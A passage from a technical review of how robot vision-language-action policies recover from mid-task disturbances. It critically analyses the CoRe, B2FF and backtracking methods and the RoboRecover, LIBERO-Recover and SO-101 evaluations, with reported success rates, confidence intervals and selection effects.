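Two laboratories can test the same trained policy on the same disturbance and get different results because their robots take in new observations at different times. *RESETTLE* runs π0.5 with eight actions per prediction on one benchmark and five on another. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating the policy and its execution method together. For a mid-task perturbation, that means reporting at least the following.

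| What to report | Why it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Prediction and execution horizons | They determine how far ahead the policy plans and how long the robot acts without a new observation |
| Action rate, in training and testing | It changes the age of the observations and can change the speed of the arm |
| Inference time and computer used | A slower computer adds delay and may leave gaps between chunks |
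| Synchronous or asynchronous inference, and how chunks join | The robot may pause, jerk or continue smoothly |
| Training checkpoint | The best execution horizon can differ between checkpoints |
| Time from the disturbance to the next observation, and to the first action based on it | It shows whether the policy had a chance to respond |

Simulated tests also need to specify whether objects keep moving while the policy computes. If the simulator pauses during inference, a slow policy's delay does not hurt its results.

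The times in the last row can change how a tester interprets a failure. A robot that executes 50 actions at 30 Hz may go 1.67 seconds without using a new image. If someone moves the cup one second before the gripper closes, the robot may miss it before the policy receives an image of the new position. The trial then shows that the execution horizon was too long for that disturbance, but not whether the policy could have recovered with a newer image.

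## How do vision-language-action models respond when a person changes the scene?

In two experiments that counted outcomes, unmodified vision-language-action models (VLAs) failed much more often after a disturbance than without one, even though their pretraining on images and text seems to prepare them to turn a new image into a suitable new motion. A new image helps after a disturbance only if the policy can do this. Developers have shown their robots continuing after someone interferes.

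### What developers have shown

Parada (2025) wrote in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its first Gemini Robotics VLA, that the robot can replan if an object slips from its grasp or someone moves an item. TechRadar's *Gemini just got physical and you should prepare for a robot revolution* describes one of the videos, in which researchers asked the robot to put grapes in a bowl and then moved the bowl while the arm was working. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate.

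In the newest version, a vision-language model plans the steps and tracks progress, while a VLA moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Parada claims that the robot can correct itself if a step fails, but gives no count of such corrections and doesn't mention anyone moving objects mid-task. With two models, a recovery may depend more on the planner than on the VLA. If a cup falls, for example, the planner can instruct the VLA to pick it up again.

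Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, publishes more figures, though not for this kind of test. Its *π0.7* (2026) compares success rates for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, but reports no count of trials in which a person interferes. In an explanation of compounding error, the company acknowledges that it is hard to make a VLA succeed consistently, even though occasional success is relatively easy.

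Toyota Research Institute describes a video in which Atlas, a humanoid robot it trains with Boston Dynamics, packs and sorts while researchers close the lid of a box and slide the box across the floor. Boston Dynamics explains that early versions of the policy did not react when a part fell or a lid closed. The team then demonstrated how to recover from such disturbances and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. Atlas therefore learned its reactions in the video at least partly from human demonstrations.

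Boston Dynamics doesn't report how many trials included a disturbance either. Its policy follows language instructions, but the design is closer to Diffusion Policy than to a VLA, and the developers list VLA architectures as future work.

Like the *ARSTAG* recordings, these videos don't show how often the robots recover. If a robot recovers in 20% of attempts, a team that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one recovery. Nothing suggests that these developers selected successes this way, but readers can't rule it out without a count of attempts.

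### Counted trials on a real arm

*Imagining Recovery* introduces CoRe (Counterfactual Realignment), a system that takes over from a VLA when something disturbs it and later returns control. The experimenters also ran the VLA without CoRe, which shows what the model can do unaided.

The experimenters fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations each of picking, placing and pushing, using a tennis ball, a box, a bottle and two plates. None of the demonstrations included a disturbance. In 60 undisturbed trials, the policy succeeded 58 times. They then introduced five kinds of change, each in 20 trials spread over early, middle and late moments. They paired runs with and without CoRe, starting both from the same layout.

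| Change during the task | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden twist of all the arm's joints | 9/20 | 17/20 |
| An operator moves all three objects | 4/20 | 19/20 |
| New instruction: pick up a different object | 6/20 | 18/20 |
| New instruction: push instead of picking | 1/20 | 18/20 |
| New instruction: push, in conflict with the placing task under way | 1/20 | 18/20 |

π0.5 succeeded in 21 of 100 trials without CoRe and 90 of 100 with it. But 60 of those trials changed the instruction, so they tested task switching rather than recovery. In the 40 trials with a physical disturbance, π0.5 succeeded 13 times without CoRe (33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 48%) and 36 times with it.

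The controller held the arm still while the operator moved the objects. The policy then received a new image of a scene at rest, so delays from action chunks can't explain its 16 failures. The policy may have failed because it couldn't handle the new layout at all, or because the arm was already partway through a motion. The experiment did not include trials with the same layouts and the arm in its normal starting position, which could have distinguished these causes.

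Some of the failures were dangerous. Of the 100 runs without CoRe, 21 ended in a collision or an emergency stop, compared with five of the runs with CoRe.

### Which disturbances are hardest?

The paper's simulated tests show more clearly how different VLAs respond to different disturbances. They use ten long LIBERO tasks, with one disturbance per trial and 600 trials for each result below.

| Unmodified VLA | Arm knocked | Gripper forced open | Target moved 12 cm | Target tipped over |
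|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 37.0% | 65.0% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| X-VLA | 60.5% | 51.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.7% | 65.0% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 21.3% | 65.0% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15.7% | 46.0% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| OpenVLA | 3.3% | 41.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

Five of the six VLAs did best when the simulator forced the gripper open to drop the object. This is probably because a dropped object often lands close to the gripper and still looks like something to pick up, so repeating the grasp may be enough.

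X-VLA is the exception, as it coped best with a knocked arm but rarely succeeded when the target object moved. The way it represents actions may partly explain this. X-VLA predicts 30 target positions for the gripper at a time, so after a knock, the next position can bring the arm back to its planned path. But if the object has moved, the same positions lead the arm to the old location. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 instead predict changes in position, which don't automatically cancel out a knock.

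Simulator results don't always match those from the real arm. When the instruction changed from placing to pushing, π0.5 without CoRe succeeded in 85% of simulated trials but only 1 in 20 on the real arm. The simulated policy had trained on 1,000 scripted demonstrations per skill, ten times as many as the real-arm policy, and the objects and layouts also differed.

### Does it matter when the change happens?

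The experimenters introduced each change 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through the relevant part of the task, using each policy's fastest undisturbed runs to set the timing. The table shows the simulation results for π0.5 without CoRe.

| Change | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction (average of nine task pairs) | 59.6% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Physical disturbance (average of four kinds) | 45.6% | 41.0% | 43.8% |
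| Arm knocked | 35.0% | 29.5% | 46.5% |
| Gripper forced open | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Target moved | 51.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Target tipped over | 30.5% | 25.0% | 28.5% |

*Imagining Recovery* concludes that timing matters a great deal for instruction changes and hardly at all for physical disturbances. The averages for π0.5 support this. Its success rate varied by about 41 percentage points depending on when the instruction changed, and by 5 depending on when the physical change occurred. The timing of instruction changes had a smaller effect on the other two VLAs in that test, at 12 points for π0 and 8 for GR00T N1.7, though their success rates were already too low to fall much further.

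The physical average also combines opposite effects of timing that partly cancel out. π0.5's success rate was 14 points lower when the target moved late instead of early, which is unlikely to be chance with 200 trials at each timing. Four of the other five VLAs also did worse when the target moved late. But π0.5 succeeded more often when a knock on the arm came late.

Instruction changes may not be harder simply because they come late. In one pair of tasks, π0.5 was building a pyramid of cubes when the instruction changed to picking up the leftover cube. It succeeded in 98% of trials when the change came early, 0% when it came midway, and 99% when it came late. The paper attributes such failures to the policy locking on to the object it is already handling. If so, the difficulty depends mainly on what the gripper is doing when the new instruction arrives.

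The comparison between physical changes and new instructions is also less direct than it appears, because the simulator always moved or tipped the target before the gripper touched it, even in the "late" trials, while a new instruction could arrive after the robot had grasped something. A test that moved objects both before and after contact might show that timing matters for physical changes too. The published results for the real arm without CoRe don't separate early from late changes, so the finding about timing comes only from simulation.

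### How CoRe restores a familiar scene

CoRe doesn't change the VLA's weights. It works in five steps.

1. Each time the VLA makes a prediction, CoRe compares the network's internal activity with activity from successful runs. If the difference exceeds a threshold three times in a row, CoRe stops the task.
2. It searches its recording of the run for the latest moment from which the robot could still continue normally.
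3. It calculates what the VLA would have done from that moment. To do this, it builds artificial camera images from stored depth data, feeds them to the VLA, and computes where each action would take the arm. It stops just before the arm would touch anything.
4. It works out which displaced objects need to go back. It repeats the calculation with some of them left where they are, and chooses the smallest set whose return keeps the arm's path nearly the same. Objects that the instruction mentions always belong to this set.
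5. The robot returns those objects, moves its arm to the calculated position, and gives control back to the VLA.

The measure in step 1 is the Mahalanobis distance:

s = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)]

Here z is the current activity, z̄ is its average over successful runs, and Σ describes how much it normally varies in each direction. A deviation counts for more if it is in a direction where the activity normally varies little.

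When someone moves the target, CoRe uses a separate motion planner to pick it up and put it back in its expected position, rather than helping the VLA reach for it in its new place. In 11 of 13 recoveries after the operator rearranged the table, the robot returned only the object named in the instruction. These trials still count as recoveries, but the rise from 4 to 19 successes is little evidence of whether the VLA can adapt to a new layout. CoRe would also be a poor choice if a person had moved the object for a good reason, such as keeping a cup away from the edge of a table.

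In the simulated LIBERO trials, CoRe wrote the restored positions directly into the simulator instead of having the arm pick up the objects. π0.5's average success rate after a disturbance rose from 43.5% to 88.2%. The experimenters then weighted each success by the probability that the arm could have grasped the objects, which lowered the figure to 81.9%.

Resetting everything works almost as well as CoRe. In 270 simulated trials with changed instructions, returning the arm and objects to their starting positions succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for CoRe, a difference that could easily be chance. CoRe's calculation clearly reduced the work, since the robot moved 0.67 objects per trial instead of 1.18 and needed 74 further steps instead of 109. On the real arm, a typical recovery took 9.7 seconds of planning and 8.8 seconds of movement, and usually didn't require moving any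 object.

### Choosing a future imagined before the disturbance

*Back to the Familiar Future* describes a method, B2FF, that leaves the objects where they are. It works with UD-VLA, a model that generates an image of what the scene should look like next, along with the actions to get there. In ordinary use, the model produces the future image v and the actions a together from the instruction I and the current camera image o:

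(v, a) ~ π(v, a | I, o)

After a disturbance, o shows an unfamiliar scene. The model may then generate a poor future image and choose actions that lead toward it. B2FF avoids this by preparing the future images in advance. Before the robot moves, the model imagines the next stage of the task from the undisturbed starting image, then imagines another stage from that result, and so on for 12 stages. After a disturbance, B2FF chooses one of these images, v*, and asks the model only for actions:

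a ~ π(a | I, o, v*)

The actions still depend on the current camera image, but the intended result dates from before the disturbance. If a tester pushes the gripper away from a mug, v* might show the gripper around the mug, and the model has to reach the mug from the gripper's new position.

A small additional network chooses among up to five images, ranging from one stage back to four stages ahead. It learned from 400 disturbed situations in which the experimenters tried every image and recorded whether the robot then completed the task.

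Unmodified UD-VLA succeeded in 91.3% of ordinary LIBERO trials. With one disturbance per trial, usually around the time of grasping, it succeeded in 56.3% of 480 trials. The table splits the disturbed trials into three groups of 160, with averages calculated from the paper's detailed results. In the middle row, the model generates a new future image from an image of the disturbed scene and keeps it fixed for a while, as B2FF does with its chosen image.

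| Method | Gripper moved 4–10 cm | Object moved 1–6 cm | Object laid on its side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-VLA, unmodified | 55.6% | 57.5% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| New future from the disturbed image | 65.0% | 62.5% | 51.3% | 59.6% |
| B2FF, future imagined beforehand | 85.6% | 73.8% | 62.5% | 74.0% |

The older images gave a 14.4-point advantage over a new prediction (12.3 in the paper's text). They helped most when only the gripper had moved. For objects lying on their sides, the 7-point gain over unmodified UD-VLA could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the imagined images show every object as it would have been without the disturbance. They remain accurate if only the arm has moved, but they show a fallen bottle as upright.

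The unmodified model's 57.5% success rate with moved objects probably includes some lucky grasps like those in Grant and colleagues' simulation, since some of the shifts were only 1 to 2 cm.

B2FF's 74.0% success rate also depends on the experimenters telling the system when the disturbance happened. When B2FF had to detect this from the robot's own movement and joint data, it succeeded in 64.4% of trials, and its gain over the unmodified model fell from 18 points to 8. In one group of tasks, B2FF succeeded in 73.3% of trials if it started immediately and in 58.3%, the same rate as unmodified UD-VLA, if it started 40 simulator steps late.

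In 90 trials on a real arm, testers shifted either the gripper or the target object. B2FF succeeded in 55 (61%), which the paper reports was better than the unmodified model. Preparing the imagined images took about 190 seconds before each simulated task, so the method would need to be much faster for everyday use.

### Does pretraining on broad data help?

Boston Dynamics says there is growing evidence that policies trained on many different tasks recover better than specialists, but gives no figures. *Back to the Familiar Future* offers some indirect support. On the same disturbances, the success rate of a diffusion policy without a pretrained vision-language model fell from 73.3% to 26.9%, a little over a third of its ordinary level. MolmoAct, another VLA, fell from 86.8% to 48.3%, and UD-VLA fell from 91.3% to 56.3%, so both kept more than half of their ordinary success rate.

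This is what one would expect if pretraining helps, but the policies also differ in architecture and in how they generate actions, and these differences can have a large effect by themselves. OpenVLA-OFT starts from the same pretrained model as OpenVLA but uses a different fine-tuning method and generates continuous actions. In the simulated tests in *Imagining Recovery*, OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate after a disturbance was 26.9%, about twice OpenVLA's 12.8%.

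To test the effect of pretraining fairly, researchers could train one version of a model with broad pretraining data and one without, keep the network, demonstrations and execution horizon the same, and give both versions the same disturbances. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *E0* to test whether their way of generating actions was better. They retrained π0 and π0.5, which share E0's backbone network, under the same conditions.

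Even then, researchers would need to check what the broad data contained. π0.7's training data includes robots' own attempts, some of them poor, with labels for speed and quality. These attempts probably include mistakes and corrections, so a policy trained on them might recover well because it learned from examples of recovery, not because the data covers many tasks. Atlas's policy was trained on many tasks and more than one type of robot, but Boston Dynamics credits its reactions to demonstrations of recovery.

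In the real-arm trials, π0.5 recovered from 13 of 40 physical disturbances, so broad pretraining was clearly not enough to make it recover reliably. But the experimenters had fine-tuned the whole network on 300 undisturbed demonstrations, which may have weakened some of what it learned in pretraining. They did not test a version with less fine-tuning or one also trained on recoveries, so the low success rate could be due to the fine-tuning as much as to the limits of pretraining.

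## How often do policies recover when all start from the same disturbed state?

In simulated tests that start every policy from the same disturbed states, average recovery success rates range from about 10% to 64%. These rates depend as much on how the test developers chose the states as on the policy. The two largest tests are *RoboRecover* and LIBERO-Recover. *CARE* (2026) introduces a third, FSR-Bench, for two-armed robots.

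### How RoboRecover recreates a disturbed state

*RoboRecover* contains 2,000 disturbed states, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. On each platform, 200 states are for testing and 800 are for developing recovery methods. The set includes only states from which four reference policies had a combined recovery rate of 10% to 90%.

*Action-prefix replay* recreates a state by resetting the simulator to the start of the original attempt and repeating the recorded actions up to the moment the annotators selected. The policy being tested then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps.

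Replay works only if the simulator behaves the same way each time. If the gripper touches a cup slightly further to one side, it may tip the cup over instead of pushing it, changing everything that follows. The developers therefore checked that the gripper and objects ended up within 2 mm of their original positions. They also required the last five camera frames to score above 0.99 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. About 97% of the candidates passed.

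### Clean success and recovery

Six policies attempted the test states on each platform. Four of the six had also served as reference policies when the developers selected the states.

| Platform and policy | Type | Helped select the states | Clean success rate | Recovery success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| LIBERO: Fast-WAM | World-action model | No | 96.83% | 54.00% |
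| LIBERO: Cosmos-Policy | World-action model | No | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| LIBERO: UnifoLM | VLA | Yes | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| LIBERO: Being-H0.5 | VLA | Yes | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| LIBERO: π0 | VLA | Yes | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| RoboTwin: LingBot-VA | World-action model | No | 83.75% | 59.50% |
| RoboTwin: X-VLA | VLA | Yes | 54.33% | 49.83% |
| RoboTwin: Fast-WAM | World-action model | No | 81.00% | 49.33% |
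| RoboTwin: LingBot-VLA | VLA | Yes | 64.33% | 43.20% |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA | VLA | Yes | 42.67% | 33.03% |
| RoboTwin: π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 34.50% | 32.60% |

UnifoLM had the highest clean success rate on LIBERO but recovered much less often than π0.5. The 16-point gap in recovery has a 95% interval of about 9 to 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At these success rates, UnifoLM would still complete more tasks than π0.5 unless disturbances put the robot into states like these in more than about 22% of attempts.

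Success in undisturbed trials predicts recovery better on RoboTwin than on LIBERO. On RoboTwin, the same policy is best on both measures, and the same two are the worst. On LIBERO, all six policies succeed in at least 85% of undisturbed trials, so their success rates differ by at most 15 percentage points.

The drop from clean success to recovery success doesn't measure how much damage a disturbance does. π0.5 lost only two points on RoboTwin, perhaps because some disturbed states come after part of the task is complete, and because the developers removed states from which the reference policies almost never recovered. π0.5 ranks first on LIBERO but last on RoboTwin, so neither rank describes it in general.

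A policy that does well when the scene is changed before it starts won't necessarily recover well from a disturbance mid-task. On LIBERO-Plus, which makes this kind of change, Cosmos-Policy has a published score of 82.2% and Fast-WAM 51.5%, but the two score about the same from RoboRecover's disturbed states.

A policy's recovery rate can also vary widely between stages of a task. LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of trials when the gripper was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 22% when the robot was badly positioned while placing one. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of trials in the placing case.

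### Do policies do worse after their own errors?

All the RoboTwin test states come from failed attempts by four of the policies. When a policy started from states in its own failed attempts, it recovered in 15% to 20% of trials. The best of the other five policies recovered in 58% to 70% of trials from the same states. *RoboRecover* concludes that one policy can recover from many of the errors that cause another to fail.

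That is true, but the comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. The table adds two averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Policy that produced the failures | Its recovery rate from them | Best other policy | Average of the five others | Its recovery rate from other policies' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA (24 states) | 17.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 54.2% |
| LingBot-VLA (37) | 19.8% | 70.3% | 56.5% | 48.5% |
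| SmolVLA (83) | 17.3% | 61.5% | 50.9% | 44.2% |
| π0.5 (56) | 15.2% | 67.3% | 45.2% | 39.4% |

Choosing the best of five policies after seeing the results adds 10 to 22 points to the gap. The average of the five is a fairer comparison, but it is still 30 to 37 points above the rate of the policy that failed.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from selection, since each policy had already failed at least once from every state it produced. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of recovering from half of all states and a 10% chance from the other half, for an average of 50%. If testers try each state once and keep only those where the policy fails, nine in ten will come from the harder half, and its expected recovery rate on a second try drops to 18%. Selection alone causes this drop, even if the policy's own errors aren't especially hard for it.

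More generally, if the chance of recovery varies between states with mean m and variance v, the expected rate after one failure is

m − v/(1 − m)

The paper's confidence intervals give an estimate of the variance, because wide intervals mean that a policy's results differ greatly between states. With the last column of the table as m, the formula gives rates of roughly 7% to 25% for the four policies, depending on the assumed number of repeated trials. The observed rates of 15% to 20% are within that range, so selection alone could explain why these policies did so badly from their own failures.

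Selection doesn't explain why the other five policies did well, averaging 45% to 57%. If the same states were difficult for every policy, these five would also have scored poorly, so different states are probably difficult for different policies. The screening exaggerates this somewhat, because a state from which one reference policy failed to recover could stay in the test only if the reference policies still recovered at least twice in 20 trials.

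The developers could check the effect of selection without running new trials, because each reference policy made five screening attempts from every state. For each policy, they could keep the states from which its first attempt failed and score its other four attempts. If the recovery rate is about as low from states that other policies produced as from the policy's own, the low rate is caused by selection and not by a special weakness after its own errors.

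*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes a similar problem in language-model testing. It found signs that questions collected to defeat one model were disproportionately hard for that model.

The rankings also depend on which policies produced the disturbed states. SmolVLA is 16 points behind Fast-WAM on RoboTwin overall, but slightly ahead (44.2% to 40.7%) on the 117 states that came from other policies' failures. π0.5 stays about 17 points behind Fast-WAM when the states from π0.5's own failures are left out. On LIBERO, Cosmos-Policy beats π0.5 by 70.5% to 58.1% on the 42 states from ordinary policy runs. Without the 12 states that π0.5 produced, π0.5 leads by 69.3% to 62.0%, though only 30 states remain.

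The paper also calculates that picking the best policy for each state in hindsight would give a 91.8% success rate on LIBERO, compared with 64.4% for π0.5 alone. Part of that improvement is luck, because choosing the best set of five trials for each state would give about 80% even if all states were equally hard and the six policies differed only in their average success rates.

### Going back to an earlier state

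The developers used the 800 LIBERO training states to develop two ways of helping π0.5 recover, then tested both on the 200 test states. *Reversion* starts the policy 30 simulator steps before the disturbed state. *Correction* leaves the state unchanged but gives control for 30 steps to a second network, a copy of π0.5 trained further on other policies' successful recoveries in situations where π0.5 usually failed.

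They also trained a monitor, based on a vision-language model, to detect problems. In the monitored versions, π0.5 continues from the disturbed state until the monitor first reports one.

| Method on LIBERO | Recovery success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Monitor and correction | 75.5% |
| Monitor and reversion | 77.0% |

The monitor's training data labelled every frame from the disturbed state onward as abnormal, so a perfect monitor would respond immediately and the results would match those without it. Any real gain must therefore come from trials where it responded late or not at all, perhaps because π0.5 was already recovering. On RoboTwin, the monitor intervened in 152 of X-VLA's 200 trials, and reversion succeeded 59.0% of the time with the monitor and 54.5% without it. These gains of a few points may also be partly due to chance.

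A person controlling the robot from the disturbed state completed 82% of 50 LIBERO tasks. This suggests the states are hard even for a human operator, at least with the handheld controller used in the simulator.

Reversion returns everything in the simulator to its earlier position, including a cup that the arm has knocked over, which a real robot can't do. The results show that π0.5 does better when less has gone wrong. But reversion also gives the policy a chance to avoid the error, so some of the successes don't involve recovering from it.

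A real robot can retrace its own movements. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) add a small network that reads a VLA's internal activity and predicts whether the attempt will fail. If the predicted risk is high, the arm goes back along its recent path and the unchanged VLA tries again. The controller reverses the arm's actual movements rather than its commands, because a command to push through a table may have produced no movement to undo. Backtracking doesn't return objects to their earlier positions, and the retreating arm may displace them further.

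In simulation, this raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. Failures fell by between 19% and 48%. The trials started normally, so the figures aren't comparable with RoboRecover's.

Retreating can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. If a method rescues a fraction c of failures and disrupts a fraction b of successes, the change in the success rate is

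cF − bS

where F and S are the original shares of failures and successes. On one group of short tasks, π0.5 had 124 successes for every failure, so disrupting just 1% of the successes would cancel the benefit of rescuing every failure.

### How LIBERO-Recover chose and graded its states

Liu and colleagues built 2,178 recovery scenarios. They collected more states than RoboRecover has in its test sets, and used a vision-language model for the first round of labelling.

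1. Six policies attempted 130 LIBERO tasks while a computer recorded video and the simulator's state.
2. Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, watched each video and identified the earliest moment at which the robot's actions went wrong.
3. A program retrieved the recorded positions of the robot and objects for the selected failure.
4. The same model assigned a recovery level, a type of failure and the smallest corrective action needed.
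5. Four people with experience of operating robots reviewed the labels, and could accept, revise or flag them.
6. Policies trained further on human recoveries ran the ordinary tasks again and supplied more failures. States used for that training stayed out of the test.

The paper's appendix describes reviewers checking the complete video for each label, but its statement on AI use refers to checking samples, so it is unclear whether a person reviewed every label. A mistake at step 2 could start the policy too early, when the task is still easy, and a mistake at step 4 would put the result in the wrong level.

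Each policy made ten attempts per scenario. The table averages the published results of six policies, four VLAs and two world-action models.

| LIBERO task group | Retry the action | Adapt the action | Restore the object | Clear or restore something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 23.7% | 9.6% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Object | 38.3% | 35.0% | 24.0% | 5.1% |
| Goal | 46.9% | 26.8% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
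| LIBERO-100 | 23.4% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Average of the groups | 33.1% | 21.6% | 13.6% | 3.1% |

Policies recover far more often when they only need to repeat an action than when they must first repair the scene. Liu and colleagues emphasise that recovery drops when policies must restore an object rather than adapt an action, which they interpret as a shift from correcting movements to reasoning about the state of the scene. The drop is large in the Goal group, moderate in the Object group and only two points in LIBERO-100. In the Spatial group, the average rises slightly.

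The harder levels also require more steps, so a policy has more chances to make a new mistake. Lower success at those levels is not by itself evidence that the policy failed to identify what needed repairing.

Comparisons between individual policies need more caution. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have identical scores in seven of the 16 combinations of task group and level, and six of those seven scores are above zero. This is unlikely to be a coincidence given how many trials each score summarises, and may be a reporting error.

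### Does training on recoveries help?

Liu and colleagues collected 3,184 human recoveries and trained policies further on a mix of these and ordinary demonstrations. Average recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. (The paper's text gives 20.8% as OpenVLA-OFT's starting rate, but the figures in its table average 23.0%.) Success without disturbances barely changed, going from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

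The training didn't reliably teach the robot to adjust to a changed object. After an orange-juice container and a moka pot fell over, a policy trained on the mixture still approached them with grasps meant for upright objects.

Even these small gains may not come from the recovery data. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FailPoint-X* that the experiment had no policy trained for equally long on ordinary demonstrations alone. Their own experiment included one. They ran a π0.5 checkpoint until it failed, and a person took over from those failures to demonstrate 2,320 recoveries. One copy of the checkpoint trained on the recoveries, and another trained for the same number of updates on ordinary demonstrations. They then started both copies from the same failures, which they had kept out of training.

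On the 240 failures in the main comparison, the copy trained on recoveries succeeded 29.4 percentage points more often. But from ordinary starting states, its success rate was 30.0 points below that of the original π0.5. Adding ordinary demonstrations to the training data reduced this loss to 16.5 points but also lowered the recovery rate. Under a stricter time limit, the loss from ordinary starting states was 33.2 points without those demonstrations and 30.9 with them, an improvement of only 2.3 points.

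Several differences could explain why recovery improved so much more in this experiment than in LIBERO-Recover. The recoveries started from failures of the same checkpoint that later trained on them, and the copy with the 29.4-point gain trained only on these recoveries. In LIBERO-Recover, the failures came from several policies, and human recoveries made up 40% of the training frames. The choice of test states may also have contributed, because the experimenters chose states from which the original π0.5 had failed. A copy could have done better from those states simply by behaving very differently.

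### Recovery on a low-cost real arm

Yu and Qiu ran 80 trials per policy on the SO-101 arm, in which each policy had to recover from its own errors. Each had trained on 100 demonstrations per task.

| Policy | Clean success rate | Failed trials | Opportunities to recover | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 35 | 26 | 8 | 30.77% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 39 | 39 | 8 | 20.51% |
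| ACT | 33.75% | 53 | 31 | 2 | 6.45% |
| SmolVLA | 32.50% | 54 | 31 | 1 | 3.23% |

The 95% intervals for the recovery rate run from about 17% to 50% for π0.5, 11% to 36% for Wall-X, 2% to 21% for ACT and 1% to 16% for SmolVLA. The data therefore don't establish whether π0.5 or Wall-X recovers more often, or whether ACT or SmolVLA does.

The number of opportunities is also hard to interpret. Yu and Qiu define it as the total number of failure events, but for three policies it is smaller than the number of failed trials. ACT and Wall-X each failed all 20 colour-sorting trials, but ACT had seven opportunities and Wall-X had 16. If the evaluators counted an opportunity only when recovery looked possible, the recovery rate depends on their judgement.

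The study still shows that policies often failed to correct errors on the real arm. Even π0.5 recovered in fewer than a third of its recorded opportunities.

### Which policy families can be compared?

The table shows these results alongside those from the tester-made disturbances in *Back to the Familiar Future*. The LIBERO-Recover figures are averages over the four task groups and four levels.

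| Test | Starting states | Policies without a pretrained vision-language model | VLAs | World-action models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboRecover*, LIBERO | Same 200 states | Not tested | 37.8–64.4% | 52.1%, 54.0% |
| *RoboRecover*, RoboTwin | Same 200 states | Not tested | 32.6–49.8% | 49.3%, 59.5% |
| LIBERO-Recover (Liu and colleagues) | Same recorded failures | Not tested | 18.2–23.5% | 10.0%, 12.6% |
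| *Back to the Familiar Future* | Same tester-made disturbances | Diffusion policy: 26.9% | 48.3%, 56.3% | Not tested |
| SO-101 (Yu and Qiu) | Each policy's own errors | ACT: 6.5% | 3.2–30.8% | Not tested |

Comparisons within each of the first four rows are reasonably fair, because the policies faced the same disturbances. In the two RoboRecover rows, the VLAs are at a disadvantage because they were tested on their own failures. Scores from different rows can't be compared fairly. For example, π0.5 scored 64.4%, 32.6% and 30.8% in three of these tests, but the states, robots and trained weights all differed.

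The evidence on world-action models is mixed. Both world-action models in RoboRecover did better than at least three of the four VLAs on each platform, but both in LIBERO-Recover did worse than all four VLAs. Part of this difference may come from how the failures were collected. None of the RoboTwin failures came from the world-action models in RoboRecover, whereas two world-action models were among the policies that produced LIBERO-Recover's failures. The benchmarks also used different models and training methods.

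LingBot-VA has the strongest result that selection doesn't explain. When each VLA's own failures are left out, LingBot-VA still beats X-VLA by 6 points, LingBot-VLA by 9, SmolVLA by 15 and π0.5 by 22. This is evidence about one trained model on one platform, and LingBot-VA's clean success rate was also much higher than the VLAs'.

*Back to the Familiar Future* is the only paper here that compares VLAs with policies lacking a pretrained vision-language model from matched disturbances, though the policies also differ in architecture. On the SO-101, ACT recovered slightly more often than SmolVLA, a pretrained VLA. None of the five tests includes a policy trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

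## Can a policy tell that a finished step has been undone?

When someone undoes a step in plain view, the current image contains the evidence a policy needs, but some VLAs still act as if the step were finished. When the change is hidden, the policy has to remember it or look again.

In the basic test, the robot finishes a step, such as putting a cup on a shelf. The tester then takes the cup down while the robot is working on the next step, or after it has finished the whole task. To recover, the robot has to go back and redo that step without repeating the steps that are still complete. The Push-T robot did this when it turned back from the end zone, and the higher levels of LIBERO-Recover also require robots to restore objects.

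People also undo steps outside tests. *Old Is Not False* (2026) analysed 76,885 narrated actions in 86 hours of unscripted kitchen video. People closed 62% of the drawers and 73% of the fridges they had opened, and turned off 78% of the taps they had turned on, mostly within 30 seconds. The analysis matches objects by type, so closing a different drawer would also count. Even so, a robot's record that a drawer is open could soon be wrong in an ordinary kitchen.

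### What the robot can know

| What happened | Is the current image enough? | Is a record of earlier images enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took the cup off the shelf and left it on the table | Yes | Yes, if the newest image overrides the older ones |
| Someone took a pen out of a drawer in view of the camera, then closed the drawer | No | Yes, if the record includes the removal |
| Someone took the pen out while the camera faced away | No | No, and the record wrongly implies that the pen is inside |
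| The robot added salt to a pot of soup | No | Yes |

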